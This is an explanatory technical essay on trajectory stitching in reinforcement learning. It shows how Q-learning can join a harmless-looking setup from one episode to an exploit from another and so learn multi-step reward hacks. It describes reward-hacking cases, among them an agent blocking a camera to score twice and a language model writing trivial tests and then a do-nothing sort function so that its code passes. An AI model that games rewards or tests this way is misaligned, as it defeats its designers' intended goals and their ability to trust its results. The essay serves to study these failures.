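# Trajectory stitching by bootstrapped value learning as a route to multi-step exploits

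## Returns, learned values and reward exploits that take several steps

Trajectory stitching means learning a behaviour by combining segments of different recorded runs, none of which contains the whole behaviour. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Suppose an agent blocks a sensor in one run and stops there, and in another run, which starts with the sensor already blocked, it collects a reward twice when it should get it only once. After training on both runs, the agent blocks the sensor and then collects the reward twice, a sequence that neither run contains.

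Nobody demonstrated that sequence to the agent, and the designer of the reward did not want it. Some learning methods can produce it and others mostly cannot, depending on how they estimate what an action is worth. Explaining this difference first requires the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

### States, rewards and returns

In *MONA*, a paper on a training method of that name, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a small test environment, Camera Dropbox, around much the same exploit. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. Its designers want it to push one box into the hole, and the run ends when a camera detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the run continues and the agent can push in both boxes.

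The state is the situation at one moment. In Camera Dropbox, it consists of the positions of the agent and the boxes, which also determine whether something blocks the camera. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. After each action the agent receives a reward, which in Camera Dropbox is 1 for each box that drops into the hole, minus 0.01 for every step. A trajectory, or episode, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run, which in this environment lasts at most 50 steps.

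The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. An agent that pushes in one box after 10 steps gets a return of 0.90 from the start, while an agent that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes after 25 steps gets 1.75. Even if the exploit took all 50 steps, it would return 1.50, and no one-box episode can reach 1. The exploit is therefore the best behaviour under this reward, even when the agent carries it out clumsily. Farquhar and colleagues also wrote down the reward they intended, which the agent never receives. It gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, so the exploit scores zero before the step penalty.

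Many methods discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

return = r + γr′ + γ²r″ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the camera, because the rewards this makes possible come later.

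A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that chose the actions in the recorded data. It can differ from the policy the learner ends up with, since the data might come from human operators or from an older, worse version of the same agent.

How the learner gets its data also matters. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish three arrangements in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can learn from fresh episodes, acting with its current policy, updating that policy on the results and acting again. It can keep a replay buffer, which stores the experience of each successive version of the policy, and train on all of it. Or it can learn offline from a fixed dataset collected once, perhaps with an unrecorded behaviour policy. An offline learner does not interact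 with the environment until training is over.

A sequence of actions that is missing from a fixed dataset stays missing. An agent that still collects experience can try a new combination and see what reward it earns, so a behaviour it has pieced together from parts will soon appear in its data as a complete episode. Fixed datasets are therefore the cleanest setting for studying stitching, though stitching could also matter elsewhere.

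### Three targets for the value of an action

The central quantity is the action value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a stated policy. The same action can have very different values under different policies. Blocking the camera is worth slightly less than zero if the agent then wanders about until time runs out, but nearly 2 if it then pushes in both boxes.

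In a small problem the learner can keep a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. In a large one a neural network takes the place of the table. Either way, learning consists of nudging an estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [target − Q(s, a)]

The step size α sets how far each update moves the estimate toward its target, so α = 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap. Methods differ in the target they use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the three that matter most here. In the table below, r is the reward that followed action a, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent took there. max Q(s′, ·) is the highest current estimate among the actions available in s′.

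| Method | Target for Q(s, a) | What the target takes from the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | r + γr′ + γ²r″ + … | Every reward up to the end of the same episode |
| SARSA | r + γQ(s′, a′) | One reward, the next state and the next action |
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, ·) | One reward and the next state |

Monte Carlo learning uses the observed return as its target. This target doesn't depend on any other estimate, but the learner can't compute it until the episode ends. The target also reflects everything the agent did later in the episode, sensible or not.

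SARSA is named after the five items it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. It takes the reward for one step from the data and uses the current estimate Q(s′, a′) for the return from then on. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and value learning that bootstraps is called temporal-difference (TD) learning. Because SARSA uses the action the agent actually took next, it learns the value of the behaviour policy, including that policy's random exploration and mistakes.

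Q-learning is also a TD method, but it uses the action with the highest current estimate in s′ instead of the next action in the data. It therefore estimates values for a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate, even if the agent that produced the data behaved quite differently.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how far apart the targets can be. Let γ be 0.9. An agent takes action a in state s and receives nothing. In s′ it takes action a′ and receives 1, and then it takes one last action, receives 3, and the episode ends. Suppose the table currently holds the value 2 for a′ in s′, and the value 5 for another action, b, that the agent did not take in this episode. The three targets for Q(s, a) are then:

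- Monte Carlo: 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.33
- SARSA: 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.80
- Q-learning: 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.50

The Q-learning target is the highest, and it depends entirely on an action that the agent did not take in this episode. The formula uses the 5 in the same way whether it is based on rewards the agent collected in other episodes or is an arbitrary starting value that no data have corrected yet.

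Bista describes the choice between observed returns and bootstrapped targets as a trade-off between bias and variance. An observed return is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected return, but it can vary a lot between episodes because it depends on many chance events. A one-step target varies less, but any error in the estimate for s′ carries over into the estimate for s. Not every method estimates action values. Decision Transformer, for instance, learns to predict which action preceded a given return.

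### When an exploit takes several steps

Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as an agent achieving a high reward in a way that the system designer would not want if they understood it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a somewhat stricter definition, which covers only optimisation that raises the proxy reward used in training while making the true objective worse. It defines the proxy gap as the true objective minus the proxy reward. Over a whole Camera Dropbox episode, the gap is 0 for the intended behaviour and −2 for the exploit, so the exploit meets both definitions.

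All of this can happen when the learning algorithm works correctly. The exploit in Camera Dropbox has the highest return, so an agent that finds it has solved the problem as written. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from overfitting because reward hacking can happen even when what the agent learned generalises perfectly.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them reward hacks. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, without finishing the race. In another case, people watched a simulated robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the claw in front of the object, where from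 the camera's angle it looked like a successful grasp.

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into single-step and multi-step kinds. In the single-step kind, a policy takes one undesired action that receives a high reward. In the multi-step kind, a policy follows an undesired strategy with a high return, and at least two of the strategy's steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return.

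An example from another of their environments meets this criterion. A language model receives a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code. It earns a reward if the tests are valid and correct, whether or not they cover the difficult cases, and a larger reward if its code passes them. When asked to sort a list of numbers, the trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returns its input unchanged. The model needed both steps to earn the larger reward without writing code that sorts. The weak tests earn nothing extra by themselves, because thorough tests would score just as well at that stage, and the function earns little without them, because it fails any test with an unsorted list.

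(On a problem this easy the model gained almost nothing by cheating. Code that really sorts the list would also have passed. It is eight characters longer, and at a penalty of 0.002 per character that costs 0.016 of reward. On a problem that the model could not solve, the same trick would presumably be worth the full reward for the code.)

The same environment also allows single-step reward hacking, even though the task has two steps. The model can write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. This works just as well when the tests are thorough and written in good faith, so it needs no preparation in the first step.

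One weakness of the test is that its classification depends partly on how the designers divide the task into steps. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. If the model wrote its tests and its code in a single reply, the sorting trick would count as a single-step hack, even if the model wrote exactly the same text.

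The phrase "overall return" is also imprecise. Read literally, it covers almost any behavior that accumulates reward gradually. No single lap of the lagoon is enough for the CoastRunners score, so the laps are jointly necessary and individually insufficient. But the boat earns reward as soon as it hits each target, so an agent can discover the value of hitting targets one at a time. The cases that matter for stitching begin with a setup, a preparatory action that earns little or nothing by itself, and continue with an exploit, a later action that collects the undeserved reward. Dharna and colleagues report one from the video game StarCraft II, where agents received reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The agents learned to avoid destroying units whose shields grow back, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. Waiting earns no reward itself and is useful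 only because the agents then damage the shields again.

A setup also tends to look harmless. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes multi-step strategies as individually innocuous actions that jointly produce an unintended outcome. In a box-pushing task, for example, pushing a box along the bottom row of the grid does not look suspicious. Looking harmless to an observer is a different property from being insufficient on its own to earn the exploit's reward, but the two often go together.

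This structure might offer some protection, since an agent can hardly repeat a trick it has never come across. Some evidence suggests that finding the trick is harder than repeating it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games and a hack available that involved the hidden solution. Two of the five models never used the hack in this setting. The other three often needed several games to discover it, but a model that had used it once was almost certain to use it again. The models were learning from their recent history rather than through training, so the result applies to training only by analogy.

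If the analogy held, exploits with a setup should be rare. Suppose one episode in a hundred contains the setup, and an agent that completes the setup goes on to the exploit one time in a hundred. Then only one episode in ten thousand contains both. A dataset of a thousand episodes would include about ten setups and most likely no complete exploit. It could also include episodes in which the sensor was already blocked at the start and the agent collected the reward twice. An engineer who searched the dataset for the full sequence would probably find nothing and might reasonably call the data clean. Whether that conclusion is safe depends on whether the learning method has to sample the whole exploit in order to learn it.

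## How a value update joins a setup to an exploit from another episode

Q-learning can learn a multi-step exploit without sampling the whole exploit in a single episode. An example with two states and four actions can be checked by hand and shows where other ways of estimating value fail.

An agent starts in state s0 and has two options there. "Honest" does the job as intended, earns 1 and ends the episode. "Setup" costs 0.1 and leads to a second state, w. In w the agent can "tidy", which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or "exploit", which ends it with a reward of 3. If the exploit involves a blocked sensor, then w is the state in which something covers the sensor, and tidying means uncovering it again. There is no discounting, so γ = 1. The learner has a fixed dataset of 110 episodes:

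| Episodes | Starting state | Actions | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | s0 | honest | 1 |
| 50 | s0 | setup, then tidy | −0.1 |
| 10 | w | exploit | 3 |

The best behaviour from s0 is to set up and then exploit, for a return of 2.9, but no episode contains that sequence. Every agent that set up went on to tidy, and every agent that exploited started its episode in w. The two kinds of episode share only the state w, so w is the waypoint where the setup segment ends and the exploit segment begins.

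### Three values for the same setup

The honest, tidy and exploit actions each end the episode, so their values are their immediate rewards of 1, 0 and 3. The methods differ only in their estimate of the fourth action value, Q(s0, setup).

Monte Carlo learning averages the returns that followed the setup. All fifty were −0.1, so Q(s0, setup) = −0.1 and the agent chooses honest. The agent has also learned that exploiting is worth 3, and it would exploit if it started in w. But Monte Carlo learning updates an action's value only with returns from episodes that include that action, and no episode with a setup returned 3.

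TD evaluation of the behaviour policy bootstraps from the value of the next state. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the rule for state values, which moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′). Of the sixty episodes that pass through w, fifty earned 0 from there and ten earned 3, so V(w) = 30/60 = 0.5, and the setup is worth −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. This is more than any return that followed a setup in the data, but less than 1, so the agent still chooses honest.

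SARSA, in the form given earlier, would not get even this far. After a setup, the next action in the same episode was always tidy, so the SARSA target is −0.1 + 0, the same as for Monte Carlo. To draw on the exploiting episodes, the update needs a value for w as a whole, averaged over everything that agents did there. (A variant called Expected SARSA does this averaging.)

Q-learning uses the better of the two actions in w, so the setup is worth −0.1 + max(0, 3) = 2.9.

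| Method | What it takes w to be worth after a setup | Q(s0, setup) | Choice in s0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | 0, from the same episodes | −0.1 | honest |
| TD evaluation | 0.5, the average over all visits | 0.4 | honest |
| Q-learning | 3, the better action | 2.9 | setup |

Only Q-learning puts the setup above 1. Its agent takes the setup in s0, arrives in w and exploits.

### The updates in order

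Suppose all values start at 0 and the step size α is 1, which does no harm here because nothing in the example is random. If the learner happens to process an exploiting episode first, it needs just two updates. Q(w, exploit) becomes 3, and the next setup transition makes Q(s0, setup) equal to 2.9. In a less convenient order, the learner reaches the setup before w has its value:

| Update | Recorded step | Target | Result |
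| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | honest in s0 | 1 | Q(s0, honest) = 1 |
| 2 | setup in s0, leading to w | −0.1 + max(0, 0) | Q(s0, setup) = −0.1 |
| 3 | tidy in w | 0 | Q(w, tidy) = 0 |
| 4 | exploit in w | 3 | Q(w, exploit) = 3 |
| 5 | setup in s0, leading to w | −0.1 + max(0, 3) | Q(s0, setup) = 2.9 |

After update 4, the learner has processed every kind of step in the dataset, but its estimates still favor honest. Update 5 completes the join by replaying the step from update 2, without any new experience. The result differs only because the estimate for w has changed since then. A learner that used each step once in this order and then discarded it would finish with −0.1.

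Smaller step sizes slow this down a little. With α = 0.1 and the episodes in the order of the first table, the setup's value is about −0.1 and the exploit's is 1.95 after one pass through the data. After the second pass, the setup's value is 1.84, already well above the value of honest.

Sutton (1988) traces the idea of correcting an earlier estimate with a later one to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to modify the earlier evaluation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, says TD methods have the practical benefit of learning from incomplete sequences of experience, because they don't wait for an episode to end before they update. If a recording broke off just after a setup, as the agent reached w, Q-learning could still use that step, but Monte Carlo learning couldn't, because it would have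 no return.

### Pooling at w and choosing the better action

In the Q-learning update, bootstrapping pools the data at w, so outcomes in one set of episodes affect the value of an action taken in another. The maximum then takes the exploit's value instead of averaging it with the value of tidy.

Pooling by itself is harmless and often useful. *Temporal-Difference Learning* includes an exercise about a driver with long experience of driving home from work who moves to a new office building but still enters the highway at the same place, which corresponds to w. With TD updates, the driver can keep the old estimates for the journey from that point and needs to learn only the stretch before it.

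Without the maximum, pooling leads to the exploit only if exploiting is common enough. With n exploiting episodes instead of ten, TD evaluation gives

Q(s0, setup) = −0.1 + 3n / (50 + n)

which exceeds 1 once n reaches 29. For Q-learning a single exploiting episode is enough, since the maximum ignores how often agents took each action. Removing most of the exploiting episodes from this dataset would therefore change the TD evaluation a good deal and the Q-learning result not at all. (A single episode is enough here because the rewards are fixed. With noisy rewards, a maximum over poorly supported estimates tends to be too high.)

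The 0.5 for w is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how many episodes of each kind the dataset contains. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) treats this as an error to correct when the aim is to evaluate a particular policy. The method reweights the updates so that each action counts according to its probability under that policy, instead of its frequency in the data. For a policy that exploits half the time, w would be worth 1.5 and the setup 1.4, which is already more than honest is worth. For a policy that always exploits, the setup would be worth 2.9.

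Taking the maximum without pooling doesn't produce the exploit either. A Monte Carlo learner can compare the actions in w, find that 3 is more than 0 and choose the exploit there. But the returns recorded after a setup stay at −0.1, so the agent never goes to w.

The maximum does not have to be part of the update. A learner can reach the same result by alternating between TD evaluation of a policy and improvement of that policy, on the same 110 episodes:

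1. It evaluates the behaviour policy. In w, exploit is worth 3 and tidy 0. In s0, honest is worth 1 and setup 0.4.
2. It switches to the better action in each state. The new policy is honest in s0 and exploits in w.
3. It evaluates the new policy. Since this policy always exploits in w, w is now worth 3 and the setup 2.9.
4. It switches again, and now takes the setup in s0.

The policy after step 2 would pass any test that starts in s0, because it never reaches w from there. A method that stops after one round of improvement keeps this policy, but another round replaces it, even with the same data and reward.

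### Longer chains

An exploit may need several preparatory steps. Suppose there are three setups in a row, each costing 0.1, followed by an exploit worth 3, and suppose that each of these four segments occurs only in its own set of episodes. At every waypoint the agent can also tidy for 0, and in s0 it can still be honest for 1. In each sweep, the learner updates every action once, using the values from the end of the previous sweep:

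| After sweep | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3 |

The value of the exploit travels back one step per sweep. With k segments of one step each, it reaches the first setup in sweep k, and that setup ends up worth 3 − 0.1(k − 1). If the segments are longer, the number of steps determines the number of sweeps. Until the last sweep, nothing changes in s0. After three sweeps the agent there is as honest as it was after one, even though most of the chain is already in place. (Updating from the end of the chain backwards would take a single sweep, and replay in random order usually falls somewhere in between.)

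*Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) notes that this can slow learning considerably when chains of actions are long. It describes two compromises between one-step bootstrapping and Monte Carlo learning. An n-step method adds up n observed rewards before bootstrapping. Eligibility traces blend targets of different lengths, with a parameter λ that runs from 0 for one-step bootstrapping to 1 for Monte Carlo.

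Both speed up the flow of value along a single recorded trajectory, but they can weaken the join between trajectories. In the original example, a two-step target for the setup includes the reward for the tidy that followed it, and comes to −0.1. A simple blend gives

(1 − λ) × 2.9 + λ × (−0.1) = 2.9 − 3λ

so the agent prefers the setup only if λ is below about 0.63. This depends on the version of the method. Some versions stop adding observed rewards as soon as the recorded action differs from the one the learner would choose, and these keep the full 2.9.

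Dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. For long chains, it can need far less data than methods that use information about whole trajectories. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, point out that dynamic programming only needs data that cover the individual transitions, while whole-trajectory methods may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. In one of their examples, a deterministic environment with four states, the informative returns occur with probability at most 10^(−H/2) in episodes of H steps, which is at most one episode in ten billion when H is 20.

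### The model that the data imply

Q-learning doesn't build a model of its environment, but it reaches the same answer as a planner using a model fitted to the data. Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates the corresponding result for TD evaluation with eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B and then ends, with no reward at either step. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with 0.

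B earned 1 on six of eight visits, so it is worth 0.75. There are two reasonable answers for A. Batch Monte Carlo learning gives 0, the only return observed from A. Batch TD learning, which goes through the same data repeatedly until the values stop changing, gives 0.75 because A always led to B.

The Monte Carlo answer for A fits the existing data perfectly. The TD answer is exactly right for a model in which each transition's probability equals its observed frequency in the data. This model is Markov, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state, so it makes no difference that the one visit to B from A ended badly. If the real process is also Markov, the TD answer should do better on future data.

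*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves the counterpart for Q-learning, which is that a tabular Q-learner sampling from a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of the model built from the batch's transition counts. In the model for the example with 110 episodes, the setup leads to w with certainty, and exploiting in w earns 3. Q-learning finds the best path in the model, and the two-step exploit is a path in the model even though it is not a trajectory in the data.

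The estimate of 2.9 is correct only if w really is a single state. Suppose the exploit worked in the ten episodes because the sensor was faulty, and the state description leaves out the fault. The exploit would then fail for an agent that covers a working sensor. The agent's estimate of 2.9 would be wrong, but an offline learner would have no way to find this out and would still take the setup.

### Other ways into w

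The example has a condition built into it that is easy to overlook. Ten episodes began in w, so the agents in those episodes got there without the setup. Suppose instead that the setup is the only way into w, and that these ten agents also started in s0. The ten episodes now contain the setup followed by the exploit and return 2.9 each. Monte Carlo learning averages all sixty returns that followed a setup:

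(50 × (−0.1) + 10 × 2.9) / 60 = 0.4

This is exactly what TD evaluation gives. Q-learning still arrives at 2.9 and exploits, but it does not need to join episodes because the dataset contains ten complete demonstrations. These have the highest returns in the dataset, so an engineer who sorted the episodes by return would see them first.

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) proves a related general result. Its coupling coefficient is the fraction of visits to a later state that came after a visit to an earlier one. For the setup and w, it is 50/60 in the original data and 60/60 in the altered version. In large samples, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's equals a weighted average of these coefficients over the later states. If no trajectories enter the later states from elsewhere, the ratio is 1 and TD has no advantage.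 The theorem is about the accuracy of value estimates, not exploits, but the same condition determines whether there is anything to stitch.

So an exploit that needs stitching must have a waypoint that agents can also reach in some other way. This is a real restriction, though there are several ordinary ways to meet it:

- Engineers may start episodes from many different states so that the agent gets practice in rare situations. Some of those episodes might start with the sensor already covered.
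- Accidents happen. A box falls in front of a camera, and the robot continues working and logging data.
- Another agent can create the state. A technician covers the sensor for maintenance, for example, or a second robot parks in front of it.
- The data may come from several tasks. Covering the sensor could be a normal part of one task and a setup for an exploit in another.
- There may be a more expensive route to the same state.

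The last case is probably the hardest to notice. Suppose the ten exploiting agents started in s0 and reached w by a slow route with a total penalty of 2.5. Their episodes would return 0.5, less than an honest episode. The full exploit would be in the dataset, but a search for suspiciously high returns would miss it because no episode would return more than 1. Q-learning would combine the lower-penalty setup with the exploit and again compute a value of 2.9.

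The example's data appear to come from a mixture of sources. If all agents had followed one policy in w and exploited one time in six, the chance that none of the fifty agents that took the setup would exploit is about 1 in 9,000. More likely, the agents that started in w behaved differently from the others. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) analyses such mixtures, in which the policies behind the data differ by user, goal, instruction or starting state. In its five-state example, no policy ever travels from state 2 to state 4, so collecting more data from the same policies would never produce that trajectory. Because the trajectories overlap in state 3, dynamic programming can still pass the reward back from 4 to 3 to 2.

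A robotics experiment has the same structure with a harmless goal. In *COG*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to take an object out of a drawer. In the data for this task, the drawer was always open at the start. A second dataset, collected earlier, showed the arm opening and closing drawers and moving other objects, but never touching the object in the drawer. The researchers gave every step in it a reward of zero. The closed drawer corresponds to s0 and the open drawer to w, and opening it is a setup that earns no reward.

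Singh and colleagues then tested the arm with the drawer closed. It succeeded in 68 percent of trials when trained on both datasets, but never without the older data. Imitation learning on handpicked successful trajectories succeeded in 27 percent. When the arm first had to clear an obstruction or close another drawer that was in the way, it succeeded in 76 to 78 percent of trials, so the extra segment did not make the task noticeably harder. On a real robot, the same method succeeded in 7 of 8 trials with a closed drawer. The method is a conservative form of value learning that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, much like the four steps above, without a planner or a list of separate skills. It does not depend on whether the designers would approve of the final reward.

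Robot cameras never record exactly the same image twice, so to pool data across episodes, the network in this experiment must have treated similar images of open drawers as roughly the same state. Cheikhi and Russo give the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all of which lead to one checkout page. If the state is simply "checkout", TD learning pools the data from all 100 versions. If the state also includes which version the customer saw, TD can't pool the data and behaves like Monte Carlo. Similarly, if w included whether the agent had covered the sensor itself or found it covered, the 110 episodes would no longer all share that state, and no value would pass from the exploit to the setup.

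Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that outside small tabular problems, trajectories almost never meet in exactly the same state. They trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a six-by-six grid, then tested them on moves to the diagonally opposite quarter, which require two of the practised moves in a row. With one box, a TD method with a neural network solved nearly all the test problems, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test than in training. With four boxes, the TD method solved none of the test problems. The agents often moved one box on towards the goal before the others had reached the intermediate quarter, creating arrangements that had never occurred in training.

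## What counts as stitching and what it requires

Researchers use "stitching" for several abilities, and a learner can have some of them without being able to assemble an exploit. The definition in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a result better than every recorded trajectory. Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the combined trajectory be absent from the dataset, so joining two poor segments also counts. The exploit in the 110-episode example meets both definitions if "better" means a higher return under the flawed reward.

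### Three abilities under one word

Ghugare and colleagues find three distinct properties behind the informal use of the word, and they say which of them the two standard TD methods have:

| Property | SARSA | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferring paths that are rare in the data but better than the common ones | yes | yes |
| Evaluating policies other than those that gathered the data, and improving on them repeatedly | no | yes |
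| Connecting states that never occur in the same trajectory | yes | yes |

By SARSA they mean Expected SARSA. The plain version can miss a connection, as it did in the 110-episode example.

Stitching makes it more efficient to learn to prefer rare paths. If a short route appears in one trajectory out of a thousand, a TD method can assemble more examples of it from pieces of other trajectories, though an engineer could also collect more data. More data may not help at all with connecting states.

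A stitched exploit always requires a method that can connect states from different trajectories, since no recorded trajectory contains both the setup and the exploit. It usually also requires repeated improvement. In the 110-episode example, TD evaluation connected the setup to the exploit, but the agent still did not use the exploit.

### Pairs of states that never share a trajectory

Ghugare and colleagues formally define the ability to connect states, which they call combinatorial generalisation. Their definition is for agents that receive a goal, meaning a state to reach, instead of a reward.

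Suppose that several policies gathered the data. Write β_h(a | s) for the policy in context h, where h might stand for a particular user or instruction. Each trajectory comes from one of these policies from start to finish, and the dataset does not record which. Plain imitation of the pooled data gives an average policy:

β(a | s) = Σ_h β_h(a | s) p(h | s)

Here p(h | s) is the probability that an agent in state s was following β_h. Each recorded agent draws a context once and keeps it, but an agent that follows β effectively draws a new context at every step, so it can begin a trajectory like one user and finish it like another.

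Now let f(s, g) measure how well a trained agent π gets from state s to goal g, for example by its success rate. The combinatorial generalisation of π is its test performance minus its training performance:

E_β [f(s, g)] − E_h E_βh [f(s, g)]

Test performance is measured on pairs of a state s and a later state g produced by the average policy β, while training performance uses pairs produced by a single policy β_h drawn at random. With the usual discounting, the weight of g given s is (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = g | s_0 = s). If the difference, test minus training, is near zero, the agent handles new pairs about as well as familiar ones. A large negative difference means it handles new pairs much worse.

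It is not obvious that the two sets of pairs differ at all, because the average policy spends exactly as much time in each state as the recorded agents did. The five-state example shows that they do. Its two actions are "up" and "right". One policy goes up from state 2 through 3 to 5, and the other goes right from 1 through 3 to 4. An agent that reaches 4 or 5 stays there. If each policy supplies half the data, the average policy chooses up or right in state 3 with equal probability, and the pairs that start in state 2 have these weights:

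| Pair (s, g) | Recorded policies | Average policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 5) | γ²(1 − γ)/2 | γ²(1 − γ)/4 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | γ²(1 − γ)/4 |

With γ = 0.9, the pair (2, 4) has a weight of about 0.02 under the average policy. (The paper gives (1 − γ)²/4, which seems to be an error in summing the series, but the argument only needs a weight above zero.) Under each of the recorded policies, the weight is zero. An audit that checked single states would find all of them in the data, and a search for trajectories from 2 to 4 would return none.

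In intermediate cases, an agent changes context a fixed number of times per trajectory. Ghugare and colleagues prove that allowing more changes never reduces the set of goals such agents can reach. Combining a setup from one source with an exploit from another requires one change, and a chain of four segments from four sources requires three.

The definition can also be used to check whether a benchmark tests for stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that in the maze datasets of D4RL, a standard benchmark partly meant to test for it, most of the test pairs already occurred together in the training data. A newer benchmark, OGBench, has "stitch" datasets made of short fragments, none of which reaches the goals used in evaluation. *MSPR* (2026) reports results on five of these environments. In the versions without images, a goal-conditioned form of Q-learning averaged 32, the same as goal-conditioned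 imitation, while a method that also chose intermediate subgoals averaged 87. So a method can have all three properties when its values are stored in a table and still gain little from them when it uses a neural network.

### Shared and mismatched waypoints

One likely reason is how rarely recorded trajectories meet in exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz and colleagues therefore classify test problems by whether the segments share a waypoint:

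| Case | What the data contain | What the test asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stitching | Complete trajectories from starts to goals | A new start and goal of the same kind |
| Exact stitching | s → w and w → g, but never s → g | s → g |
| Generalised stitching | s → w′ and w″ → g, with no waypoint common to both | s → g |

The exploit in the 110-episode example is exact stitching, because both kinds of episode contain w. If the setup instead covered the sensor with a box, while in the exploiting episodes a cloth had fallen over it, joining them would be generalised stitching. This would work only if the learner treated the box and the cloth as interchangeable.

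Stitching problems also differ in whether the agent stays in familiar states while it carries out the new combination. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a problem closed if every test solution can stay inside M, the set of states in the training data, and open if efficient solutions are likely to leave it.

An exact problem can be open, and a generalised problem can be closed. The task of moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter of a grid is exact but open, because carrying one box ahead of the others takes the agent outside M. In another of their tasks, every training episode starts with some boxes already on their targets, but the test starts with none there. The training segments therefore have no common waypoint, which makes the problem generalised. It is also closed, because the targets are part of the goal, not the state, and every arrangement of boxes is familiar when considered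 without the targets.

An exploit could arise in the same way. A robot might block the camera while still holding the box it should have put down first. The estimates for that state would be guesses, so the exploit would be less reliable but still possible.

### What a network treats as the same state

Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant on a sheet of paper with a fly in an empty room. The ant often crosses its own path, but the fly almost never does, because it moves in three dimensions. More detailed states make crossings even rarer. Three boxes on a four-by-four grid can be arranged in 560 ways, and eight boxes on a five-by-five grid in more than a million.

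A neural network can still join trajectories that don't cross, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for states that the network represents similarly. *DiffStitch* (2024) distinguishes trajectories that intersect, which TD learning can join directly, from trajectories that only pass close to each other, where the join depends on how the value network generalises. For trajectories further apart, it generates an artificial segment to connect them.

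"Close" is harder to define than it sounds. Two points on either side of a wall are close in space, but an agent may need many steps to get from one to the other. Baek and colleagues deal with this by learning a representation in which the distance between two states corresponds to the minimum number of steps between them. They then group nearby states from different trajectories into one node of a graph and search the graph for a shortest path. On the task that depends most on stitching, their method scored 88.3, and the best earlier method 1.0. (The method also filters out inefficient transitions, so the grouping may not deserve all the credit.)

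An ordinary value network has no such safeguard. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, used Monte Carlo and TD learning to train value networks on 100 random trajectories in small layouts with walls. One layout had two separate rooms, with a reward in only one of them. Both methods made errors next to the wall. The Monte Carlo errors stayed there, but the TD errors spread through the room without a reward and made it look valuable. The network had wrongly smoothed its value estimates across the wall, and bootstrapping passed those estimates on to other states, just as it passes value on from a real waypoint.

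### Conditions for a stitched exploit

For a learner with a fixed dataset to stitch together an exploit that works, five things have to be true:

1. The data contain both the setup and the exploit.
2. The learner treats the state in which the setup ends as the state in which the exploit begins.
3. Training passes value back across that state.
4. The learner assumes that it will choose the better action there, and acts accordingly.
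5. The exploit really pays when it follows the setup.

Small changes to the 110-episode example break these conditions one at a time.

The simplest requirement is that the data contain both segments. Without the ten exploiting episodes, the exploit's value stays at its initial 0, the setup is worth −0.1, and the agent behaves honestly. Without the fifty setup episodes, the agent learns that exploiting in w is worth 3 but has no data on how to reach w. Neither segment has to come from an agent that was trying to cheat.

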